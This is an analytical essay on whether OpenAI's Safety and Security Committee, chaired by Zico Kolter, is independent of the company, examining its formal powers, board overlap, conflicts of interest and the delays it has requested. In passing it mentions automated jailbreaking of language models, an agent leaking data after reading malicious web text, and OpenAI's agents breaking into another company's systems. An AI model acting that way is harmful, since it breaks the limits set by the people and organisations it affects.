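# Criticism of the independence of OpenAI's safety oversight under Zico Kolter

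## The Safety and Security Committee, its chair and its formal powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the authority to hold back the company's AI models. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since September 2024. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, but watchdog groups, former employees and journalists doubt that it can check the company in practice.

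The dispute is about whether a committee of OpenAI's own directors can stop the company from releasing an unsafe model. This is a narrower question than whether OpenAI has a good safety record, which also depends on luck and on mistakes that even an independent committee might not prevent. OpenAI's latest written commitments at least set an upper limit on what the committee could do. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small AI policy nonprofit Encode, said the commitments "could be a really big deal if the board members take them seriously", but that they could also turn out to be just words on paper.

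### From advisory panel to oversight committee

OpenAI's board created the committee on May 28, 2024, as an advisory body that would make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI mentioned in the same post that it had begun training its next frontier model. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, led the committee. The other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees also had seats, including the chief scientist and the head of security, so six of the nine founding members worked for the company whose decisions they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

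Kolter joined the board and the committee that August. He heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and studies robustness, which is roughly whether a model keeps behaving properly when someone tries to make it misbehave. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, he developed the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. In 2023 his team showed that automated optimization could get around the safeguards of large language models. He has worked with industry throughout his career, and when OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment, he was chief expert at Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup.

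On September 16, 2024, when the 90-day review ended, OpenAI made the SSC "an independent Board oversight committee" under Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer on it. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, took Altman's removal as an apparent answer to worries about conflicts of interest. The background to those worries included the resignation of the safety researcher Jan Leike, who quit before the committee existed and accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products".

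The committee's powers grew too. Company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations before major releases, and it would approve a new framework setting out what a model must pass before launch. It could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", on which Altman still sat. That wording doesn't make clear whether the committee could delay a model that the rest of the board wanted to release.

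Kolter is still chair. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He is a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists D'Angelo and Nakasone as members as of June 2026. It is unclear whether Seligman is still a member. She was still a Foundation director in September 2026, but the June profile mentions only her seat on the board. O'Brien counted four members in November 2025, which is consistent with her having stayed. If she is still on the committee, it now has five members.

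### A nonprofit in control of a corporation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, under the nonprofit's control, to pay for the research. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. A new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

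That plan could go ahead only if two state attorneys general did not object, because the assets at stake belonged to a charity. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a separate claim because state law makes his office the main supervisor of charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

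Under pressure from both, OpenAI changed course in 2025 and kept the nonprofit in control. The restructuring closed that October. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its owners. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that California would not oppose the plan in court.

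The Foundation's control doesn't come from owning most of the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it held 26% of the equity when the deal closed, slightly less than Microsoft's 27% or so; employees, former employees and investors had the remaining 47%. Control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors. It can also remove them, but here it has company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss directors as well, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. (Not For Private Gain is a coalition critical of the restructuring. Calvin is one of the people who sign its reports.)

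The attorneys general supervise charities but have no comparable power over an ordinary company's product decisions. Not For Private Gain noted that under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of OpenAI's business, and the attorneys general would have lost their means of intervening in it. Because the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, they can in principle step in if it allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would have lost that power if OpenAI had moved the same four people, with the same powers, onto the corporation's board.

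### What the California memorandum grants

Delaware set out its conditions in a statement of no objection, and California set out its own in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Their conditions on the SSC are largely the same. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs deal with the SSC.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its public purpose against the financial interests of stockholders. Under paragraph 8, OpenAI agreed to a stricter rule in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. On safety and security issues, the board must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". The rule also applies to the decisions of SSC members.

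Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important concession the states won. It departs from normal company law, but it has limits. It covers only safety and security, and the coalition had regretted in 2025 that it left out issues such as lobbying. It also governs directors' reasons, which outsiders rarely see. A director who sincerely believes that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead could vote for a hurried release and still comply with paragraph 8.

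The committee's main powers are in paragraph 9. The SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit and keeps the authority that the nonprofit's board gave it in a resolution of September 15, 2024, the day before OpenAI announced Kolter as chair. That authority includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" behind the development and deployment of models. The nonprofit and the corporation must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The contract is presumably needed because the corporation now has its own board, and a committee of the nonprofit's board has no automatic authority over it.

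The memorandum does not define an *effective* approval right. The closest it comes is requiring that the right be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and that practice took place in private. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. That is reassuring if the earlier practice was robust, but if the committee usually just heard a briefing and agreed, the right gives it little power. Readers can't tell from the text alone which was the case.

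Under paragraph 10, the chair must be a director of the nonprofit and must not be a director of the corporation. Kolter is the only individual named in the memorandum apart from Bonta and the two people who signed for the parties, which suggests that the attorneys general cared who held the position. In place of a vote at the corporation, the chair gets "full observation rights" at all meetings of its board and its board's committees. The chair also receives all the information the corporation's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get on AI safety and security.

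Paragraph 10 makes the chair about as well informed as a director of the corporation, because it entitles him only to information that reaches the board. If a worrying test result stays with the engineers or management, the paragraph gives Kolter no right to see it. The briefings that OpenAI promised in 2024 might fill the gap, but the company promised them voluntarily, and its leadership gives them. Only the chair is barred from serving as a director of the corporation. Other SSC members may sit on both boards, and most do.

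Under paragraph 11, the committee can require "mitigation measures", which are changes that make a model safer, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore block a model that passes every test in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy for judging when a model is dangerous and what safeguards it then needs. Without this clause, whoever wrote the thresholds would in effect decide which releases the committee could stop.

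On its face, paragraph 11 also goes further than the 2024 announcement. It replaces "delay" with "halt" and drops the phrase about acting along with the full board. But Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI's internal rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, still did not mention the power. OpenAI had last revised the framework in April 2025.

Even on a generous reading, it is unclear how early the committee can act and how secure its power is. Halting a release is the only drastic step that paragraph 11 spells out. Paragraph 9 extends to "model development", so the committee could arguably stop a training run or an internal test, but neither paragraph settles this. The committee's power may also be insecure because a full board generally delegates authority to its committees and can take it back. Paragraph 11 requires the nonprofit's directors to give the attorney general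 advance notice if they decide to materially reduce the SSC's authority. It doesn't require consent or set a minimum notice period, whereas paragraph 19 requires at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the corporation's mission or control.

Notice still gives a state official the chance to object. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the attorney general is the only party representing the public, so enforcement depends on what that office knows and whether it is willing to press a dispute. The memorandum also requires senior people from the corporation to be available for meetings every quarter, and the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but it has no such requirement for the SSC.

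### The two unpublished documents

Much of this would be easier to judge if OpenAI published the two documents that paragraph 9 relies on. The first is the resolution of September 15, 2024, formally a "Unanimous Written Consent", which directors sign instead of voting at a meeting. It sets out the committee's authority, but the public has seen only the one sentence quoted in the memorandum. The second is the contract that creates the approval right. OpenAI has to give that contract, and any material amendment to it, "promptly" to California's attorney general, so Bonta's office should have a copy. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish it.

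Neither document was public as of early September 2026. Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to release the consent, and reported that the company had revealed nothing about the contractual right, "including whether it remains in place". The coalition marked paragraph 9 "presumed compliant" in its clause-by-clause review. That was fair, since it had no evidence of a breach, but nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices could check whether OpenAI had complied.

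Paragraphs 8 and 9 both depend on the phrase "safety and security", and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets those words. They might or might not cover a chatbot that damages its users' mental health, or a contract with the military. Not For Private Gain raised the military example as a test case when it asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The missing text may clarify the phrase, and may also show whether the corporation needs the committee's approval before it acts or can proceed unless the committee objects. I expect that detail to matter more than anything in the published paragraphs, because part-time directors are overseeing a company that releases models every few weeks.

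## The case that the committee is not independent enough

Critics of the SSC mostly accept that its powers look substantial on paper, but they doubt that its members are independent enough of the company to use them. Not For Private Gain (2026) makes the fullest case. Five people at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed its September report.

Doubts about the committee's independence predate OpenAI's restructuring. When OpenAI began calling the committee independent in September 2024, Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) pointed out that all its members were already OpenAI directors. The committee now has to be independent of two boards instead of one, and the two have nearly the same members.

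### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. Directors of the corporation held a majority on the committee whose approval the corporation needs. They made up three of its four members (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) if Seligman was still on the committee, or two of three if she had left.

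Committee members who also sit on the corporation's board end up checking their own decisions. Suppose the board adopts a budget that depends on launching a new model in the spring, and the committee then has to consider halting that model. Most of the committee's members would have been present for the budget discussion and may have voted for the budget.

In November 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain argued that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors is useful only if the Foundation's directors are willing to use it. The two boards have almost all the same members. If those members are loyal mainly to the corporation, the coalition wrote, the power is "effectively meaningless". It didn't accuse anyone of bad faith, but it worried that even conscientious directors would struggle to remember, in each decision, which board they were acting for.

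The overlap also makes the committee's authority less secure. If the Foundation's full board had voted in early September to narrow that authority, nine of the ten voters would have been directors of the corporation.

Several members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, have made the same complaint about the nonprofit as a whole. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, published when the restructuring closed. Orson Aguilar, who runs the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the business it was supposed to oversee.

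Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence to work well. He hoped for a "truly independent body" instead of "one that feels any pull toward profits". OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent.

OpenAI says on its website that the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to have the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because a director who votes on the corporation's board can object to a risky plan long before the committee has to consider a finished model. Dual-board directors also see the corporation's papers, but Kolter gets those as a non-voting observer, so access to information can't justify the overlap by itself.

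The mission-only rule in paragraph 8 of the memorandum offers a better reply. It legally requires a director who sits on both boards to consider only the mission when deciding whether to halt a model. This answers much of the legal objection but not Adler's concern, which is about the pressure directors feel rather than their legal duty. A director who also oversees the corporation's finances still knows what a delay would cost.

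The memorandum's remedy for divided loyalty is to require dual-board directors to take annual training on what they owe to each board (paragraph 21). The trainers are outside lawyers and the corporation's own chief compliance officer, which is an odd choice if the aim is to protect the nonprofit from the corporation's influence.

In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, *Musk v. Altman*, EyesOnOpenAI went further. According to Economic Security Project's press release *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the group wrote to Bonta asking him to re-examine whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight. It cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, which it said raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. The press release is weak evidence about the committee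 because it doesn't quote the messages or mention the SSC, and it adds nothing about Kolter.

### The second nonprofit-only director

The attorneys general evidently saw the overlap as a problem, because paragraph 14 of the memorandum required OpenAI to reduce it. Within a year of the restructuring, "at least one current [nonprofit] director (in addition to the SSC Chair)" had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so OpenAI had until late October 2026.

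The overlap grew for most of that year. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Both joined the boards of the Foundation and the corporation. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC, but he became only a non-voting observer at the corporation.

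Whether this satisfies paragraph 14 depends on what "current" means. If it means someone who was a director when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. OpenAI's own description fits that reading. It said a second director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board", which implies leaving the corporation's board, and Christiano was never on that board. On a looser reading, the nonprofit must have, by the deadline, at least one sitting director besides the chair who isn't on the corporation's board, and it now has one.

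Even the critics seem to accept the looser reading. Not For Private Gain dropped the word "current" in its summary of the clause. *OpenAI Report Card*, an undated website from autumn 2026, credits OpenAI with meeting the requirement, "but just barely", and suggests that the appointment was a public relations move made during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. The website is apparently the work of EyesOnOpenAI, since it cites the coalition's May letter as its own.

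The readings differ little for the full board. Nine of eleven directors now sit on both boards. If one of the nine had given up the corporation seat and Christiano had never joined, eight of ten would sit on both.

It matters more for the committee. With Christiano, three of the committee's five members are dual-board directors if Seligman is still there, still a majority. If she has left, two of four are. If OpenAI had also moved a committee member such as Nakasone off the corporation's board when it appointed Christiano, nonprofit-only directors would have had a majority whether or not Seligman remained. OpenAI could still do this, and it would be an easy way to answer the overlap criticism on the committee, where the overlap matters most.

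Christiano is hard to describe as a rubber stamp. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he isn't a complete outsider, but he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and then advised the US government on testing frontier models. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also said that the other committee members' seriousness encouraged him, and this judgment carries some weight because he had little reason to flatter them. But he wrote it on the day he joined, before he could have seen much of the committee's work.

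### Customers, suppliers and the test of independence

Overlap would matter less if the directors had no other stake in OpenAI's business. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors in office in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
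- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- Vélez and Vince lead companies that buy from OpenAI, which profiles both companies on its website.

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the corporation's directors to be independent, meaning they can't be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The corporation's board itself decides which directors meet this standard. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that OpenAI easily complies by a narrow definition, since Altman is the only manager on the board. The coalition still marked the provision "potentially noncompliant" because of the ties above.

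These ties are a better argument against the board's independence than against the committee's. Of the six people on the list, only D'Angelo sits on the SSC. Altman has by far the most extensive outside interests, and he left the committee in 2024. Some ties also matter more than others. BNY is a very large financial company that would manage without OpenAI, whereas a platform like Poe depends on having good models to offer.

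D'Angelo's position is the one that deserves scrutiny. He runs an OpenAI customer, and he also personally owns equity in the chip company Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which draws on evidence from the Musk trial. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Both interests would tend to favor more and faster releases. That doesn't show he has ever voted that way, and nothing public indicates whether he steps aside from any committee decisions.

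The nonprofit also has a financial incentive, and this one applies to Kolter and Christiano too. In the restructuring it received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this rewards speed and "might bias the SSC's determinations regarding model deployment". The Foundation valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in a New York Times report and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, made up $26.8 billion of that.

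This seems like the weakest of the financial arguments. The money would go to a charity, not the directors, and paragraph 8 forbids them from considering it in safety decisions. Over fifteen years, a few months' delay to one model would also rarely decide whether the warrant pays out, while a serious accident might.

### Kolter's outside work

Kolter is not among the six directors on Not For Private Gain's list, and its September report doesn't mention Gray Swan, the AI safety and security startup he was advising when OpenAI appointed him. Paragraph 15 wouldn't cover him anyway, because its test applies to the corporation's board and he isn't on it.

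This leaves a gap in the memorandum, because the rule that keeps the chair off the corporation's board also puts him outside the only paragraph that tests directors for outside interests. The same is now true of Christiano. The remaining safeguards are a director's ordinary duty of loyalty to the nonprofit and the conflict of interest policies that paragraph 16 requires. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those policies.

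Kolter could have a conflict of interest through Gray Swan, a startup that sells safety and security services to AI developers. Gray Swan would naturally like OpenAI as a customer, so a stake in the startup would give him a reason to stay on good terms with a company he may need to stop. If its customers were OpenAI's rivals, he might instead have a reason to hold OpenAI back. This conflict is hypothetical and depends on whether Kolter still has a role or a stake in Gray Swan, whether OpenAI pays the firm, and whether he recuses himself when its work comes up. The memorandum doesn't require him or OpenAI to publish any of that.

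However, the committee needs someone who can tell whether a safeguard works, and Kolter's record of defeating models' safeguards is close to ideal preparation for that. Until Christiano arrived, the other members' backgrounds were in software, the military and law. People with Kolter's knowledge tend to have ties to AI companies, so a rule against all such ties would probably leave the committee more reliant on what OpenAI's engineers tell it.

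Disclosure and recusal are therefore more sensible than exclusion, and they needn't be burdensome. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it added a one-line note that he would keep his government job but recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. A similar line about Kolter and Gray Swan would address most of the concern. Kolter's board pay should be easier to establish, since US charities have to list directors' compensation in their tax filings.

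### A part-time committee with no known staff

Even independent directors need staff to investigate for them. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company, so neither can review test results full time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the corporation. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the employees it has announced work on grants or general operations. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive.

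The Foundation can afford a team of ten or twenty analysts. It said in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and the team would cost a tiny fraction of that.

The critics' best evidence on this point is testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards. At the Musk trial in May 2026, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety".

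The question was about research, and Not For Private Gain conceded that the nonprofit isn't designed to do safety research. Taylor may only have meant that the engineers who build safeguards work at the corporation, which is true and unremarkable. But apart from giving away money, the nonprofit's main legal function is to oversee the corporation, and Taylor, its chair, left that out when he described it under oath. The omission is at least a sign of how he thinks about the nonprofit.

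On paper, the committee could have all the help it wants, because paragraph 13 obliges the corporation to give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to OpenAI's research, models and employees. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this as a duty on the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. The paragraph doesn't mention the SSC, and it requires the corporation to supply only what the nonprofit needs. If the nonprofit's board never asks for oversight staff, it is hard to say that the corporation has broken the agreement.

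The overlap and staffing arguments are stronger together, because the board entitled to settle a dispute over resources shares nine of its eleven members with the corporation's board. Staff on loan from the corporation would have a similar problem, because their careers would depend on the company they were examining. A few people employed by the Foundation and answering to Kolter would be better placed to give him bad news.

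The committee may already have such help. The agreement that implements paragraph 13 isn't public, and Not For Private Gain reports only a lack of evidence. Still, organizations usually announce such hires, and OpenAI had good reason to do so after a summer in which its agents broke into another company's systems.

Without staff of its own, the committee depends on OpenAI's employees to tell it about problems. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they appealed to the committee as a body with "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI" and did not question its independence. They also warned that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings were not about safety concerns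 or speaking out. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who are afraid to speak would be a bigger problem for this committee of five part-time directors than for one with its own investigators.

### What the public can't see

Much of the structural case rests on a lack of evidence, because OpenAI publishes little about the committee. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters in October 2025 that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, but that a lot would depend on who was on it, how active they were and how they were connected to OpenAI. A year later, the public has partial information about who the members are and very little about their activity or their connections to OpenAI.

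Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the corporation to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress toward its mission. The coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain what it counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee had intervened, and how the committee had learned of the year's incidents. The coalition also wanted figures for the committee's staff and funding, so that outsiders could track them over time. It asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers, and whether the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after the stock market listing that OpenAI is planning for 2027 or sooner.

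No such report appears to have come out by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. Paragraph 17 sets no deadline, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year. Even a prompt report could disappoint the critics, because the paragraph doesn't require any mention of the SSC and because the corporation, which is the party under oversight, would write the report.

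Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the committee held back a model over a particular weakness, publishing the details could help attackers. But that doesn't justify withholding the number of times it has intervened, the size of its staff or the rules on recusal. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and so far the committee has given outsiders almost nothing to verify. Its formal requests for delays became known only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit.

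## Kolter's answer: the power to delay releases and its use

In defense of the committee, Kolter said in a November 2025 interview that it can ask OpenAI to hold a model back until the company has dealt with a risk. He said in court in May 2026 that it had done so. He appears to have made no public statement about the committee since September 2026. He had also not commented on that summer's safety incidents by September 10, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

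### The November 2025 interview

In an interview with O'Brien for the Associated Press, published five days after the restructuring closed, Kolter said the committee could "do things like request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The words "things like" suggest that he was giving an example, so the quote doesn't show that he thought the committee could request delays but not order them.

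Kolter's claim that the agreements with the states largely confirmed existing powers is accurate for the power to delay releases, which The Verge's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* had reported in September 2024.

Kolter described a wide remit. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told O'Brien. His examples included models that help people design bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, the security of model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves), and an AI agent that leaks data after reading malicious text online. He also mentioned chatbots' effects on mental health. The parents of a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT had already sued OpenAI.

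OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", and the interview is the best public clue to what the committee thinks the phrase covers. If the chair thinks mental health is a safety issue, the committee presumably at least discusses it. But Kolter said only that these issues "need to be addressed from a safety standpoint", not that the committee would block a chatbot that was harming its users.

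When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. The committee had existed in its independent form for more than thirteen months by then, and the public had no way of knowing whether it had done either.

Calvin of Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that Kolter "seems like a good choice to be running this" and had the right sort of background. OpenAI had served Calvin with a subpoena at his home while preparing its defense against Musk. Calvin had no obvious reason to flatter the company, so his comment is good evidence that the doubts about the committee were not mainly about Kolter's competence.

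Calvin was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee itself, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff and play a robust role". Ten months later he signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence of such staff. His 2025 remarks therefore seem to endorse Kolter more than the oversight arrangement around him.

### What Kolter told the court

Kolter testified about the committee's use of this power on May 12, 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, accused its leaders of betraying its original purpose in order to make money. According to the trial transcript, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, it had "inquired about information or asked for more data prior to final review", which also ended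 up delaying the model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

The "sort of" is probably just a habit of speech, but it leaves unclear whether the committee voted on the two requests or put them in writing.

Kolter's testimony is much stronger evidence than the interview because he was under oath and gave a specific number. Other people at OpenAI would know if the number was wrong, and Musk's lawyers had reason to look for mistakes. Unless he misled the court, the claim that the committee has never done anything is false. Not For Private Gain called the testimony encouraging and rated OpenAI "compliant" on the provision that lets the committee require safety measures, a rating it gave to few of the oversight provisions.

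However, the lawyers don't seem to have questioned Kolter about his independence. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported his figure of two formal delays but no cross-examination about his or the other directors' ties to OpenAI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and warned them to stick to Musk's claims about the charitable mission. She might still have allowed a question about whether the nonprofit's safety committee could stand up to the business, since it bears on that mission.

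The trial's outcome doesn't help either side in the dispute over the committee. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims were about the company's history, and nobody had asked her to decide whether the SSC was independent.

### The 200 people behind the committee

According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter also said that about 200 people at OpenAI do the daily safety work, and he described their teams. The safety systems team builds guardrails and runs evaluations, the preparedness team handles the Preparedness Framework, and the alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values. A model policy team writes the document that sets out how models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations.

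That partly answers the complaint that five part-time directors can't examine a frontier model. The directors don't have to run the tests themselves if 200 specialists are doing it, just as a company's audit committee doesn't do the bookkeeping. But an audit committee also has an outside auditor who doesn't work for the company's management. The 200 people Kolter described all work for OpenAI's business, so they can't fill that role.

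Kolter's list also went out of date quickly. In court he had to address two teams that OpenAI had already dissolved, one working on superalignment (keeping control of AI much smarter than people) and one on AGI readiness. He said other teams were doing some of that research. Later in 2026 the company also broke up the preparedness team and moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

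There is a reasonable case for that change. The Next Web pointed out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten, and that moving the analysts closer to the engineers may improve assessments. But the change probably makes the committee's job harder. A part-time chair can question the head of a single team about every catastrophic risk. Several groups inside product teams may each see only part of the problem, and they report to people with launch dates to meet.

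### "Request" and "require"

In both the interview and the courtroom, Kolter said the committee had *requested* delays. Paragraph 11 of the memorandum with California also allows it to *require* safety measures, up to and including "halting" a release.

If the committee can only request a delay, somebody else decides whether to grant it. A delay also implies that the model will eventually be released, while a halt needn't have an end date. Kolter's phrase "until certain mitigations are met" leaves open who decides when they have been met. The committee controls the release date if it makes that decision, but if management makes it, the company could declare the problem solved and release the model.

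One innocent explanation for the softer wording is that directors rarely talk about giving orders to the managers they oversee, and a request from someone who can refuse approval is hard to turn down. If OpenAI has to obtain the committee's approval before every major launch, "We requested a delay" would be a polite way of saying "we haven't approved this yet", and the company would have to wait. Kolter's mention of a "final review" fits this explanation, because it suggests that a launch normally waits until the committee has finished.

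The word "request" may also reflect when the delays happened. Kolter's testimony covered almost twenty months, and for the first thirteen the committee worked under its 2024 powers, which it shared with the full board. If both formal delays date from that period, "request" may accurately describe what the committee could do at the time. The delays would then be no evidence of how the stronger right in the memorandum works, because the committee would not yet have used it.

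The wording matters because the memorandum ties the committee's approval right to its earlier practice, and Kolter's testimony is almost the only public evidence of that practice. The committee would be better off if its chair had said in court that it could compel a delay.

Others have described the power in stronger terms than Kolter. The 凤凰网 article says the committee has the final decision on new models, including OpenAI's Astra, but doesn't cite a source. This may well be right, but only a disagreement between OpenAI and the committee would confirm it, and there is no public record of OpenAI refusing a request from the committee or of the committee overruling a refusal.

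### What the two delays prove

The two formal delays show that the committee has used its power. On many other occasions, a release was delayed while the committee got its answers. Together, these delays make it unlikely that OpenAI treats the review as a formality to be completed after a launch date is fixed. The less formal delays may be the better evidence for Kolter's side, because they suggest that the committee reads what it receives and notices when something is missing.

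But Kolter's reported testimony doesn't specify the models, the risks, or the dates and lengths of the delays. A delay could be a three-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month wait while engineers rebuilt a safeguard. Only the second would be much evidence that the committee is willing to hold up a release when doing so seriously hurts the company.

It is also unclear who first proposed the delays. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If that group had already advised waiting, the committee was supporting OpenAI's own experts. That is useful, especially if executives were impatient, but it is a smaller achievement than stopping a model that had passed the company's tests. Paragraph 11 gives the committee the power to stop such a model,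 but there is no public example of it doing so.

One publicly known delay shows how hard it is to assign credit. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone its open-weight model, whose weights anyone would be able to download. He said the company needed more time for safety tests and to review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, added that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model once people had copies.

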